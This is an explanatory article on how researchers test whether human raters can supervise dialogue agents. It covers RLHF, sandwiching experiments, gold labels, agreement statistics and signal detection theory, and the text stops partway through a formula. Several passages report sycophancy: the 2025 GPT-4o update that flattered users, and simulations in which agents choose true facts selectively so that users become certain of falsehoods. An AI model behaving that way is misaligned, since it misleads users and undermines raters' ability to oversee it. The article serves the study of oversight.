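# Judging whether human supervision of dialogue agents works: methods and findings from cognitive science and human-computer interaction

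## What it means for people to supervise a dialogue agent successfully

Dialogue agents are AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that converse with people in ordinary language. Their developers depend on supervision, which means using human judgements to train or check an agent. Raters read the agent's answers and say which is better, or whether an answer breaks a rule, and the developers adjust the agent to produce more of what the raters approved. Supervision is limited by the raters' ability to tell good answers from bad ones. Most methods for testing that ability come from cognitive science, which studies how people think and judge, and from human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies how people use computer systems.

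Judging a dialogue agent's replies is harder than it sounds. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, an agent built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that answers questions and can search the web for support. The paper includes a discussion among several of the researchers about one of Sparrow's conversations. A user who was trying to trick Sparrow into bad behaviour asked it for help finding a boyfriend, then said that someone kind and caring, like Sparrow, would be nice. Sparrow replied that it could not feel love and that, since the user was looking for a man, it was "clearly not a male". When one researcher asked whether this reply was good, a second objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A third answered that Sparrow had assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, which the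 user had said, and the second withdrew the objection. A fourth then pointed out that the reply did not make clear that Sparrow has no gender at all.

Glaese and colleagues take this as a sign that subtle cases need several steps of discussion. In making the correction, the third author also wrongly claims that Sparrow explicitly said it does not know the user's gender. Sparrow never says so in the printed conversation, and nobody in the exchange notices the error. These people had built the agent and were discussing two short replies, whereas a rater working alone doesn't even have a colleague who might object.

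### From rating to behaviour

The usual way to train a dialogue agent on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three basic steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what raters would approve, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

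DeepMind began with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and a hand-written prompt that demonstrated good behaviour. Raters had two tasks. In one they saw an unfinished conversation with several possible continuations and picked the best. In the other they received one of Sparrow's 23 rules, such as a ban on financial advice, tried to talk the agent into breaking it, and reported whether it had. (Raters agreed with each other more often about specific rules than about harm in general.)

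Each task supplied the data for its own reward model. The preference model gives every candidate answer *i* a score *s*, and the developers fit the scores so that the probability of a rater choosing that answer from the set is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If two answers score 1 and 0, about 73% of raters should prefer the first. The rule model estimates the probability that the agent broke a given rule in a given conversation.

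In the last step, the agent writes a reply, the reward models score it, and an algorithm changes the agent's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. This step can run without a person reading the replies. DeepMind added a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model, because otherwise the agent can end up repeating a single high-scoring answer. Raters then talked to the improved agent, DeepMind used their new ratings to update the reward models, and the cycle began again.

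The agent therefore learns the raters' judgement as the reward model reconstructs it, mistakes included. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of ratings, but mistakes in a consistent direction do not, and training can amplify them. Suppose that raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 60 per cent of the time. Under the formula above, the wrong answer scores about 0.4 higher. Unless the penalty for drift prevents it, training for higher scores will then lead the agent to give the confident answer well over 60 per cent of the time, and perhaps nearly always.

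Outsiders can seldom examine the ratings. According to the online text of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released its full human preference data along with the methods for collecting it, and many new projects use feedback from AI systems instead of human ratings. People still have to judge whether the AI systems' ratings are any good.

### Three meanings of success

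A claim that supervision worked can mean that the raters judged correctly, that the trained agent behaves well, or that the people who talk to it end up with true beliefs. Raters can judge correctly and still produce an agent that behaves badly, and people can come away with false beliefs even from an agent that behaves well.

Supervision could be called successful, first, if people's ratings are accurate. Raters judged that Sparrow broke its rules in 8 per cent of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so, and that its sources usually supported its answers. Both findings depend on the raters being right, and Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can be plausible and have a supporting quotation and still be false. As a rough check on truth, some of them compared the factual claims in 200 conversations with outside sources. Half the conversations were with Sparrow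 and half with a version that could not search. They judged 82 per cent of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, against 63 per cent for the other version. They also warn that the questions were not designed to draw false answers from Sparrow, and that anyone who tries to find errors will find them.

A dialogue agent can behave badly even when raters report their reactions faithfully, if its developers have asked about the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, whose training included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that automated tests had generally looked good and that the small group of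 users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway. Its early assessment was that the new signal, together with several other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The clicks presumably reflected what users liked, but that was a poor guide to what was good for them.

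Raters can judge every reply accurately while the user still comes to believe something false. Suppose a homeowner in a cold region suspects that heat pumps cannot heat a house through the winter, and she asks an agent about them over several evenings. It tells her that a heat pump's output falls as the air outside gets colder, that the outdoor unit has to stop now and then to melt frost, and that some houses need a back-up heater. All of this is true, and every reply cites a sound source, so a rater who looks at any one reply correctly judges it accurate, relevant and well sourced. But the agent never mentions that many households in Norway heat with these machines, because its training favoured replies that took up the user's own concern. A rater who prefers such a reply to another true one has made no factual mistake. By the end of the week, the homeowner is wrongly certain that heat pumps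 cannot heat a house through the winter.

A user can become confident in a falsehood even if she reasons perfectly. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated such a user considering a yes-or-no question in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In each round she voices an opinion, the agent draws two facts and reports one, and she updates her belief by the rules of probability. Each fact points towards the truth 60 per cent of the time and away from it 40 per cent of the time. A misleading fact therefore multiplies the odds on the false answer by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, hearing twelve more misleading facts than truthful ones makes her over 99 per cent certain of the false answer.

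Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations in which a user voices an opinion and an agent replies with one of two facts, each with a 40 per cent chance of being misleading. If the agent is impartial, the user almost always reaches the truth in the long run. If it reports only true facts but picks whichever suits her opinion, it can support a false opinion whenever at least one of the two facts is misleading, which happens in 1 − 0.6² = 64 per cent of rounds. Most of the facts she hears while she holds that opinion are then misleading, and each update makes her more likely to voice it again. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each rate at which the agent chose facts to please her. Even when it did so in only one reply in ten, she became nearly certain of the false answer significantly more often than with an impartial agent. An agent free to invent facts did more damage. The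 simulated user assumed that the agent was impartial, which a real user may not. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues similarly that someone who mistakes the agent's selection for a fair sample will grow more certain with each example, even with no bias of her own.

True information can also be lost in more ordinary ways when real people use a model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what to do, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three language models from 2024, working alone with the full text, named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted those models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent. A control group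 that could use any method, and mostly chose internet search or their own knowledge, did better.

Some of the loss happened during the conversations. People left out symptoms, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations. More of the loss came afterwards, when the model had mentioned the right condition but the person did not include it in their final answer. Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. The participants were imagining the illness, and newer models may be better at drawing out missing symptoms. But the later loss happens when people use the model's answer, and it is not clear that a better answer would prevent it.

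### What cognitive science and HCI are for

Glaese and colleagues reach a similar view from their own project, which aimed to help people supervise dialogue agents. They write that whether they succeeded "depends fundamentally upon insights from cognitive science and human computer interaction". They also say that this kind of supervision works only if the humans are well informed and motivated and the data collection can withstand human error.

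Cognitive science contributes experiments on how people weigh evidence, change their minds and judge their own certainty. These can help explain why a rater went wrong and whether other raters are likely to go wrong in the same direction, which matters most once a reward model starts learning from them. HCI studies the person and the tool together, including what the screen shows, in what order, and how much effort the tool takes to use. It also uses a technique called "Wizard of Oz", in which a person secretly plays the part of a machine. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed a version without the secrecy, with people standing in for AI systems, so that researchers could test a method of supervision before any AI system was good enough to take part.

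Evidence is one of two research topics that Glaese and colleagues single out. Sparrow showed raters its sources, and its users rated it as more trustworthy than a version without them. But treating truth as a property of the agent's output misses what happens in the reader's mind. Strong beliefs can survive compelling evidence against them. One well-known explanation is motivated reasoning, the tendency to reason towards the conclusion one wants. Glaese and colleagues would like to find forms of evidence that are less vulnerable to it.

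The other topic is how specific the rules should be. A narrow rule seems easier to apply than a broad one, but narrow rules have to be more numerous, and a person can keep only a few in mind. DeepMind never asked a rater to consider more than five at once. More specific rules therefore require more raters or more passes over the same conversation. Experiments on people could, in principle, determine the right balance.

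### Why people answer wrongly

Irving, who also helped to supervise the Sparrow project, had described the general difficulty with Askell three years earlier, when both were at OpenAI. They give several reasons why people may not answer correctly when developers ask them which of two outcomes is better. One is cognitive and ethical bias, such as favouring one's own group. A direct question tends to get a quick, intuitive answer where a deliberate one would be more reliable. In a short companion post, OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), they add that people's judgement of how wrong an action is can change if the question includes the word "morally". People may also lack the necessary knowledge. Judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice requires knowledge of both medicine and law, and some questions need more expertise than any one person has. Other questions, such as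 how to play a hard chess position or design a city's transit system, may require more computation than a human can do in the time available.

Their remaining reason is that researchers may ask the wrong question. Sometimes the correct answer depends on the community. In a trust game, an experiment in which one player hands money to another who may return some of it, the correct act in one community may be to give back at least half. Researchers could learn this by asking earlier players how much a person *should* return, but asking how much most people *do* return could give them the wrong answer, however careful the raters are.

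Irving and Askell nonetheless hold that a right answer exists in such cases. It is roughly what the person would say if their biases were pointed out and they had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell also quote the economist Robert Sugden's objection that a human being is not a perfectly rational creature inside an error-prone shell, so removing the errors might not leave one definite answer. Either way, more capable systems may give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that are hard to see. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because an agent trained on human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best.

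In *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) now calls the problem systematic human error. It assumes an agent that knows more about the task than its raters do. The raters express preferences, with or without saying how confident they are, and may have help from other AI systems that are also less expert than the agent. Their judgements then shape the agent. The problem is how developers can still get good outputs from the agent despite the raters' limitations.

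AISI treats successful supervision as a matter of designing the whole arrangement. Experiments could answer most of its open questions, such as whether to give confident raters more weight, whether raters do better after discussing a case, how long they should spend on it, and whether they ignore an AI assistant or follow it too readily. AISI does not treat a user's beliefs separately, though they could count among the consequences that make an output good or bad.

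AISI also relies heavily on the assumption that each output has a quality that someone could in theory know, even if the rater cannot see it. This is reasonable for computer code, which either does its job or does not. It is harder to accept for questions of value, where Irving and Askell expect some disagreement to last even among people who have reflected as well as anyone could.

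## Choosing test questions with known answers

Developers most need to know whether raters can judge an agent's answers when nobody else can check them, but researchers can score raters only on questions that somebody can check. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same difficulty for scalable oversight, methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided. Because people struggle to evaluate such tasks, it is hard to verify that a method works. Researchers therefore test raters on substitute questions whose answers the researchers know and the raters do not.

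### What makes a good test question

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell list nine properties they want in a test task. They wrote the list for debate, in which two debaters argue for different answers and a rater picks the winner, but most of it applies to any test of raters.

1. The experimenters know the true answer. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the rater chose correctly.
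2. The false answer is plausible. If the truth is obvious, even a poor rater will choose it.
3. The debaters know more than the rater. If they don't, asking the rater directly would do just as well.
4. A complete proof would not fit within the length limit. If one debater could write it all out, the exchange between them would add nothing.
5. The rater can check some facts. If only the debaters have seen a coin land, no argument can help the rater decide which way up it is.
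6. Nothing gives the liar away. People may betray a lie through their tone of voice or a pause to invent something, and an AI system may not. Showing raters a finished transcript removes some of these signs.
7. There are enough questions, raters and debaters. Researchers will want to compare many versions of a method, and each comparison needs enough judgements to distinguish an effect from chance.
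8. The task brings out a known bias. This is optional, but it lets researchers see whether a method weakens the bias or strengthens it.
9. The task is realistic, if possible, and resembles the questions in science or ethics that people will actually want AI systems to answer.

When raters judge a single dialogue agent, the agent must know more than the rater. But a rater who can look the answer up, or spot it from the wording of the options, will score well without judging the agent. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, checks whether a question already appears on the web and whether a language model can guess the question from the answer options alone.

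Irving and Askell point out that some of these properties conflict. A question needs a known answer, which rules out questions that are too hard, but it also needs a plausible false answer, which rules out those that are too easy. The boiling point of water is well established, but raters are unlikely to believe a wrong answer. Raters can easily misjudge whether a surgeon was negligent, but so can experts, which leaves no reliable answer to score the raters against.

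Researchers can use questions that some people can answer but the raters cannot. One way is to withhold information from the raters. In an informal trial by Irving and Askell, two people argued about whether a picture showed a cat or a dog while the rater could see almost none of it. Pictures are plentiful and the answers are certain, but people don't need a dialogue agent to tell cats from dogs. Researchers can also take questions from a field that the raters don't know and have experts supply the answers. This is more realistic, but it costs more and the answers are more likely to be wrong.

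### Sandwiching

In sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, researchers choose a task at which an AI model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without using experts' help or anything experts have written. The experts then judge the result.

Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any doctor could read, along with much outdated research and uninformed opinion. The test is whether people with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice without consulting a doctor or textbook. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes how a full programme of such experiments would run. Non-experts adjust the model until they are convinced that it works. Experts compare it with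 a model trained under their own supervision, and the researchers then revise the method and start again. The goal is a method that non-experts can use successfully on the first attempt, because there will be no experts to correct them when AI systems surpass everyone.

"Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models" reports a simpler experiment, in which participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys took the place of experts. The model was an Anthropic dialogue agent with 52 billion parameters. Ten people took part, five on each of two tests. One test used MMLU, a set of exam questions on specialised subjects, and the other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes. They answered 100 questions with the agent's help and then a different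 100 without it.

| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Agent alone, simple prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Agent alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with the agent | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the agent, votes pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the agent did better than people or the agent did alone. Some asked it about each answer option separately, restarting the conversation in between to see whether it contradicted itself. Others asked it for a quotation from the story and then looked for the passage.

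The design made success easier in some ways. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked, although their accuracy rose by only 0.7 per cent on average between the first half and the second. Bowman and colleagues also left out the best unaided participant on each test, whose score (84 per cent on MMLU and 89 per cent on QuALITY) was too high for a non-expert. They acknowledge that this made it harder to observe cases where the agent doesn't help. When the pooled vote on MMLU reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was correct only 81 per cent of the time.

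Researchers have since used the idea more loosely. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) counts weak-to-strong generalisation as an example, in which a small language model's imperfect labels train a larger one without needing human raters. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) is closer to the original. A user without software expertise guides a model as it writes a product's requirements, and an expert who took no part in the writing evaluates the document. These are still laboratory tests, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

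### Where gold labels come from

A gold label is the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score a rater. One source of gold labels is agreement among experts, but these labels are wrong when the experts share a mistake. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give the example of the aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Researchers using expert agreement as the gold label in 1880 would have scored a rater who doubted the aether as wrong.

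Experts can disagree about which answer is correct. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five sets of questions with long answers that experts had checked for errors. The medical set drew on 319 exam questions, 80 per cent of which a version of GPT-4 had got wrong according to the answer key. Two clinicians answered each question, spending a median of 29 minutes on it. On 97 questions, neither chose the answer in the key. Both clinicians may have been wrong, the key may have been wrong, or medical practice in Britain may differ from practice in the United States, where the questions came from. The researchers could not tell which, so they flagged those questions as unreliable and reported results for the rest.

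Seeing the model's answers may also have swayed the clinicians, who were not shown the answer key. One clinician, who answered every question, agreed with the model on 69 per cent of the first 149 questions. After learning that the model did badly on this set, the clinician agreed with it on 58 per cent of the rest. The doctors who gave the second opinions showed no such change. Experts who supply gold labels should probably answer before they see what the agent wrote.

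Hiding a text from the raters, as in the QuALITY test, gives more reliable labels because anyone who reads the whole story can answer most of the questions. Even so, people with unlimited time matched the answer key only 93.5 per cent of the time, and some questions ask for an interpretation. The raters' difficulty is also artificial because they lack only the time to read the story. A quotation can often show them which answer is right, whereas a diagnosis can't be checked that way.

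Researchers can also plant an error in a correct answer. In the programming part of *FindTheFlaws*, GPT-4 inserted a subtle bug into each of several hundred working programs, and the team ran tests to confirm that the program now failed. These tests make the labels about as certain as they can be, but on 32 of roughly 650 problems, the two programmers who checked them disagreed with each other or with the original label, and a computer science lecturer had to decide. Outside programming, a planted error does not always make the final answer wrong. In four of 95 altered solutions to problems in mathematics, science and finance, the final answer was still correct.

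A larger worry is that planted errors may not resemble the errors agents make. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) instead uses real mistakes in language models' reasoning about physics, but these are harder to label. An author had to settle the label for 42 of the 237 pieces of reasoning, and for 16 of the 24 in the subset the paper treats as critical.

Marking where an error lies, as well as whether there is one, lets researchers check whether a rater rejected an answer for the right reason. Labels for an error's location are even less reliable than labels for its presence. When Recchia and colleagues examined code explanations that reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning, one expert's description of the flaw matched the reference description only 26 per cent of the time.

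When a question spans several specialities and nobody knows the whole answer, experts may still be able to rule out some answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses these judgements as labels. A cardiologist, for example, might not know which of four diagnoses is correct but be sure that one of them is wrong. Researchers can combine many such labels to estimate how often an agent is right.

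Reusing questions from older test sets saves money but brings the old mistakes along. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven such sets for wrong labels by examining how 114 language models answered them. Abler models normally match the gold label more often. If they match it less often, the label is probably wrong. The probability that a model of ability $\theta$ matches the label is

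$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The curve's floor, $c$, allows for lucky guesses, and $d$ is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model would match the label. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each question twice, once with $d$ fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the question if the curve fitted better with $d$ at 0.

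Language models flagged 874 of 19,164 questions (4.6 per cent), and about four-fifths of these were mislabelled or had no single best answer. One answer labelled correct claimed that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. Language models were also used to check which of the flagged labels were wrong, so this method could miss a mistake that the strongest models share.

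### What a few wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that a rater judges 1,000 answers as good or bad and is right about 900 of them, but 50 of the gold labels are wrong. If her mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes in the labels, she is right about 855 of the 950 correctly labelled answers. She is also wrong about 5 of the 50 mislabelled ones, and these count in her favour. Her measured accuracy is 86 per cent. In general, a rater with true accuracy $p$, scored against labels with error rate $e$, will appear to have accuracy

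$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

A perfect rater would score 95 per cent, and one who is right 80 per cent of the time would score 77. Everyone's score moves towards 50 per cent, but the better rater still scores higher.

Mistakes in the answer key distort scores more when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose the key mislabels 50 of 1,000 answers, and a rater judges 90 per cent of the answers correctly. If she falls for the same errors as whoever wrote the key, she is wrong about all 50 but is marked right, so she scores 95 per cent, the same as a perfect rater. If she judges all 50 correctly, she scores only 85 per cent. This could mislead an experiment on rating assistants, which are AI systems that help raters. An assistant that had learned the key's mistakes would raise raters' scores without improving their judgement.

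Choosing hard questions increases the share with wrong labels. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong labels, that a strong agent gives the true answer 90 per cent of the time, and that the researchers keep only the questions it seems to get wrong. The agent fails 95 of the 950 questions with correct labels. It also gives the true answer to 45 of the 50 with wrong labels, and these are scored as failures. Of the 140 questions kept, 32 per cent have wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found the same effect in pictures. In a sample from ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that AI models tend to classify wrongly, a human checker judged 41 per cent of the labels to be wrong.

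Discarding disputed questions removes many of the bad labels, but also some of the questions most like those where supervision is hard. In *FindTheFlaws*, experts reviewed, sentence by sentence, AI-written arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. In each subject, 16 to 23 per cent of the sentences drew an objection from only one reviewer, and Recchia and colleagues left these out when they tested AI models.

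### Questions of value

Nobody can write an answer key for a question like whether to move an elderly parent into a care home. Sandwiching doesn't help either, because it needs people who are better at answering the question than the raters. If a panel of ethicists disagrees with ordinary raters, that alone does not show the raters are wrong.

Irving and Askell's standard for such questions is reflective equilibrium, the judgement a person would reach after ideal reflection. Experimenters cannot compare ratings with it, because nobody has ever reached it. Sugden's doubt that there is one definite answer applies here too, since a person who hears the same arguments in a different order might reach a different judgement. But Irving and Askell allow an agent to leave disagreements unresolved if it recognises what it does not know and either chooses an action that is reasonable whoever turns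 out to be right or waits for people to deliberate further. Researchers can find out whether people disagree about a question, so they could at least test whether raters notice when an agent treats a disputed matter as settled.

As a practical substitute for known answers, researchers could collect quick ratings, let the same raters think longer or discuss them, and then score the quick ratings against the later ones. But with extra time, people may only find better reasons for what they already believed, and in a discussion they may follow the most confident member. When Sparrow's developers discussed its reply about love, they corrected one mistake and made another. To show that the later judgements are better, researchers would still need questions with known answers.

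Some questions of value have a partial answer. In an experiment that Irving and Askell describe, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés in response to real job advertisements, randomly assigning names that sounded White or African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a response. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a response, but most people would agree that the name should not matter. Researchers could likewise show raters two pieces of hiring advice from an agent that differ only in the applicant's name, and count how often the rating changes.

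If the rating changes, at least one of the two is wrong, but both could be wrong even if it stays the same, since a rater who approves of everything is perfectly consistent. *Can You Check That?* (2026), which is about language models that manage computer networks, notes that passing an automatic check similarly rules out only one class of wrong answers, and that some questions have nothing to check. Raters may also guess what the test is for and behave better than usual, whereas the employers who received the résumés did not know they were in an experiment.

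### Whether success carries over

Even a rater who does well on all these tests may fail on the questions that matter most. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI distinguish crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree about what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't explain how they know. Others, such as deciding what an experiment on one AI system implies about the safety of the next, are hard because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Gold labels come mostly from tasks that are crisp or easy to supervise, and a rater's skills may work only on those tasks. For example, asking for a quotation helped Bowman's participants because the answer was somewhere in the story.

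Later experiments exposed physicists' mistake about the aether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers cannot count on such a correction when they judge whether an AI system is safe, because an unsafe system might do catastrophic harm before anyone noticed the error.

Tests on questions with known answers are good at exposing failure. A rater who accepts false answers that an expert could catch is unlikely to do better where there is no expert. Success is weaker evidence, but researchers can strengthen it by testing raters in several fields and on progressively harder questions. Irving and Askell consider it essential that raters' ability carries over from one field to another. They are encouraged by the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Forecasting is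 close to judging answers that no expert can check, because nobody can check a forecast when it is made. Researchers can score the forecast after the event, though this works only for questions that events can settle.

Recchia and colleagues would also examine raters' reasons. When they tested language models as judges of physics, chemistry and biology answers, GPT-4o was about as good as the best models at telling sound solutions from flawed ones but much worse at identifying the error. If raters reach correct verdicts without identifying the error, their scores on easy questions will be a poor guide to their scores on hard ones.

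Another approach is to break a hard judgement into steps that a person can check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies this to a person questioning a single AI system over several rounds. Its guarantees depend on limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these limits are 30 and 10 per cent, a false claim survives one round at most 40 per cent of the time. If the person accepts only claims that survive all five rounds, they accept a false claim at most $0.4^5$, or about 1 per cent, of the time.

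Researchers can measure those limits only on claims whose truth they know, so they must assume that the results carry over to other claims. That assumption is more plausible for small checks than for judgments of a whole answer. The calculation also requires the limits to hold whatever happened in earlier rounds. If a rater misunderstands the claim at the start and never realises it, five rounds may catch few more errors than one. Bowkis and colleagues similarly object that existing scalable oversight methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that might all be wrong for the same reason.

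## Measuring how well raters judge

If questions have gold labels, researchers can measure how often a rater's judgements match them. This percentage gives limited information because two raters with the same score can make opposite mistakes, and the score changes with the proportion of bad answers in the test. Developers collecting ratings for training usually have no gold labels, so they can measure only how often raters agree with one another.

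### Agreement and accuracy

Raters can agree often merely because they call most answers good. Suppose two people read the same 100 answers and each calls five of them bad, but never the same five. They agree on 90 per cent of the answers, although neither has confirmed a single one of the other's objections. Krippendorff's alpha, which the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff devised, corrects for this:

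$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For two raters who each judge every answer, $D_o$ is the share of answers on which they differ. $D_e$ is the share on which they would differ by chance, if someone shuffled all their judgements and dealt them out again in pairs. If $n$ judgements include $n_g$ of "good" and $n_b$ of "bad", then

$$D_e = \frac{2\,n_g\,n_b}{n(n-1)}$$

The two raters made 200 judgements, 190 good and 10 bad, so $D_e$ is about 0.095 and alpha is about −0.05. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The general form of alpha also handles more than two raters, scales with several grades, and missing ratings, which are common because developers rarely have every rater judge every answer.

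Two raters can agree often, even after correcting for chance, and still be inaccurate. For example, both may tend to approve answers that sound confident and reject answers that sound hesitant.

| Number of answers | First rater | Second rater | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | good | good | good |
| 3 | good | good | bad |
| 3 | bad | bad | good |
| 1 | bad | bad | bad |
| 1 | good | bad | good |

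The two raters differ on one answer in ten, so $D_o$ is 0.1. Between them they said "good" 11 times and "bad" 9 times, so $D_e$ is 0.52 and alpha is 0.81. By a common rule of thumb, an alpha of 0.8 is enough to rely on the data. Yet the first rater matched the gold label on only four answers and the second on three, while random guessing would match five on average.

Agreement sets limits on accuracy. If an answer is either good or bad, exactly one of two raters who disagree about it is right. If they disagree on a share $D$ of the answers, their average accuracy therefore lies between $D/2$ and $1 - D/2$. For the two raters in the table, that is anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent, so high agreement is compatible with almost any accuracy. Low agreement proves that at least one rater is often wrong, though it may not on questions of value, where thoughtful people can reach different answers.

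Sparrow's raters agreed more about specific rules than about harm in general, but they could still have been applying the specific rules wrongly. Gold labels based on agreement have the same weakness, as the aether example showed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people fact-check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Its gold labels were the majority verdicts of three raters specially trained in fact-checking. The researchers reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate.

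### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well a rater can tell good answers from bad ones (her sensitivity) from how readily she calls an answer bad (her criterion). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) traces the theory back to Gustav Fechner, who studied the perception of weight in the nineteenth century. Someone who repeatedly compares a 20-gram weight with an 18-gram one will sometimes feel that the lighter one is heavier. This happens because the sensation varies from one attempt to the next, not because she is guessing.

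Each answer leaves a rater with some impression of how bad it is. Bad answers leave a stronger impression on average, but a few good ones seem worse than they are and a few bad ones seem fine. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, the impressions from good answers and those from bad answers follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The rater decides how strong an impression must be before she flags the answer. The lower she sets this threshold, the more bad answers she catches and the more good ones she wrongly flags.

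Researchers need two numbers to tell the curves from the bar: the hit rate $H$, which is the share of bad answers she flags, and the false-alarm rate $F$, the share of good answers she flags. They must therefore test her on both kinds of answer. A rater who flags every bad answer might simply be flagging everything, and according to OECS, researchers still make the mistake of testing people on one kind of item and reporting an accuracy score. The two measures are

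$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so $z(0.5)$ is 0, and about 84 per cent lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two curves, and is 0 for a rater who cannot tell good answers from bad. The criterion, $c$, is 0 if the rater sets the threshold for flagging midway between the curves, negative if she flags readily, and positive if she is reluctant to flag.

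Suppose that rater A flags 90 per cent of bad answers and 40 per cent of good ones, while rater B flags 60 per cent of bad answers and 10 per cent of good ones. For A, $z(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $z(0.4)$ is −0.25, which gives a $d'$ of 1.53 and a $c$ of −0.51. For B, $z(0.6)$ is 0.25 and $z(0.1)$ is −1.28, which gives the same $d'$ but a $c$ of 0.51. By this measure, the two raters distinguish bad answers from good ones equally well, but A flags answers more readily.

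| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers flagged | 90% | 60% |
| Good answers flagged | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Criterion, $c$ | −0.51 | +0.51 |
| Accuracy if half the answers are bad | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy if 2% of the answers are bad | 61% | 89% |

The two raters are equally good at telling good answers from bad, and they score the same on a test in which half the answers are bad. But a well-trained agent may rarely give bad answers. If 20 of 1,000 answers are bad, A catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 392 good answers, while B catches 12 and wrongly flags 98. B's accuracy is much higher, at 89 per cent against A's 61 per cent, even though B misses eight bad answers and A misses two. A rater who flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 98 per cent.

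Which rater is more useful depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A catches six more bad answers than B but raises 294 more false alarms, or 49 for each extra bad answer caught. If a second reader checks everything the raters flag, A is worth the extra work when the bad answers contain dangerous medical advice, but probably not when they contain clumsy sentences. Accuracy does not reflect this difference because it counts every mistake equally.

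The theory also shows what would happen if researchers paid raters for accuracy alone. With equal costs for both kinds of mistake, the criterion that gives the highest accuracy is

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

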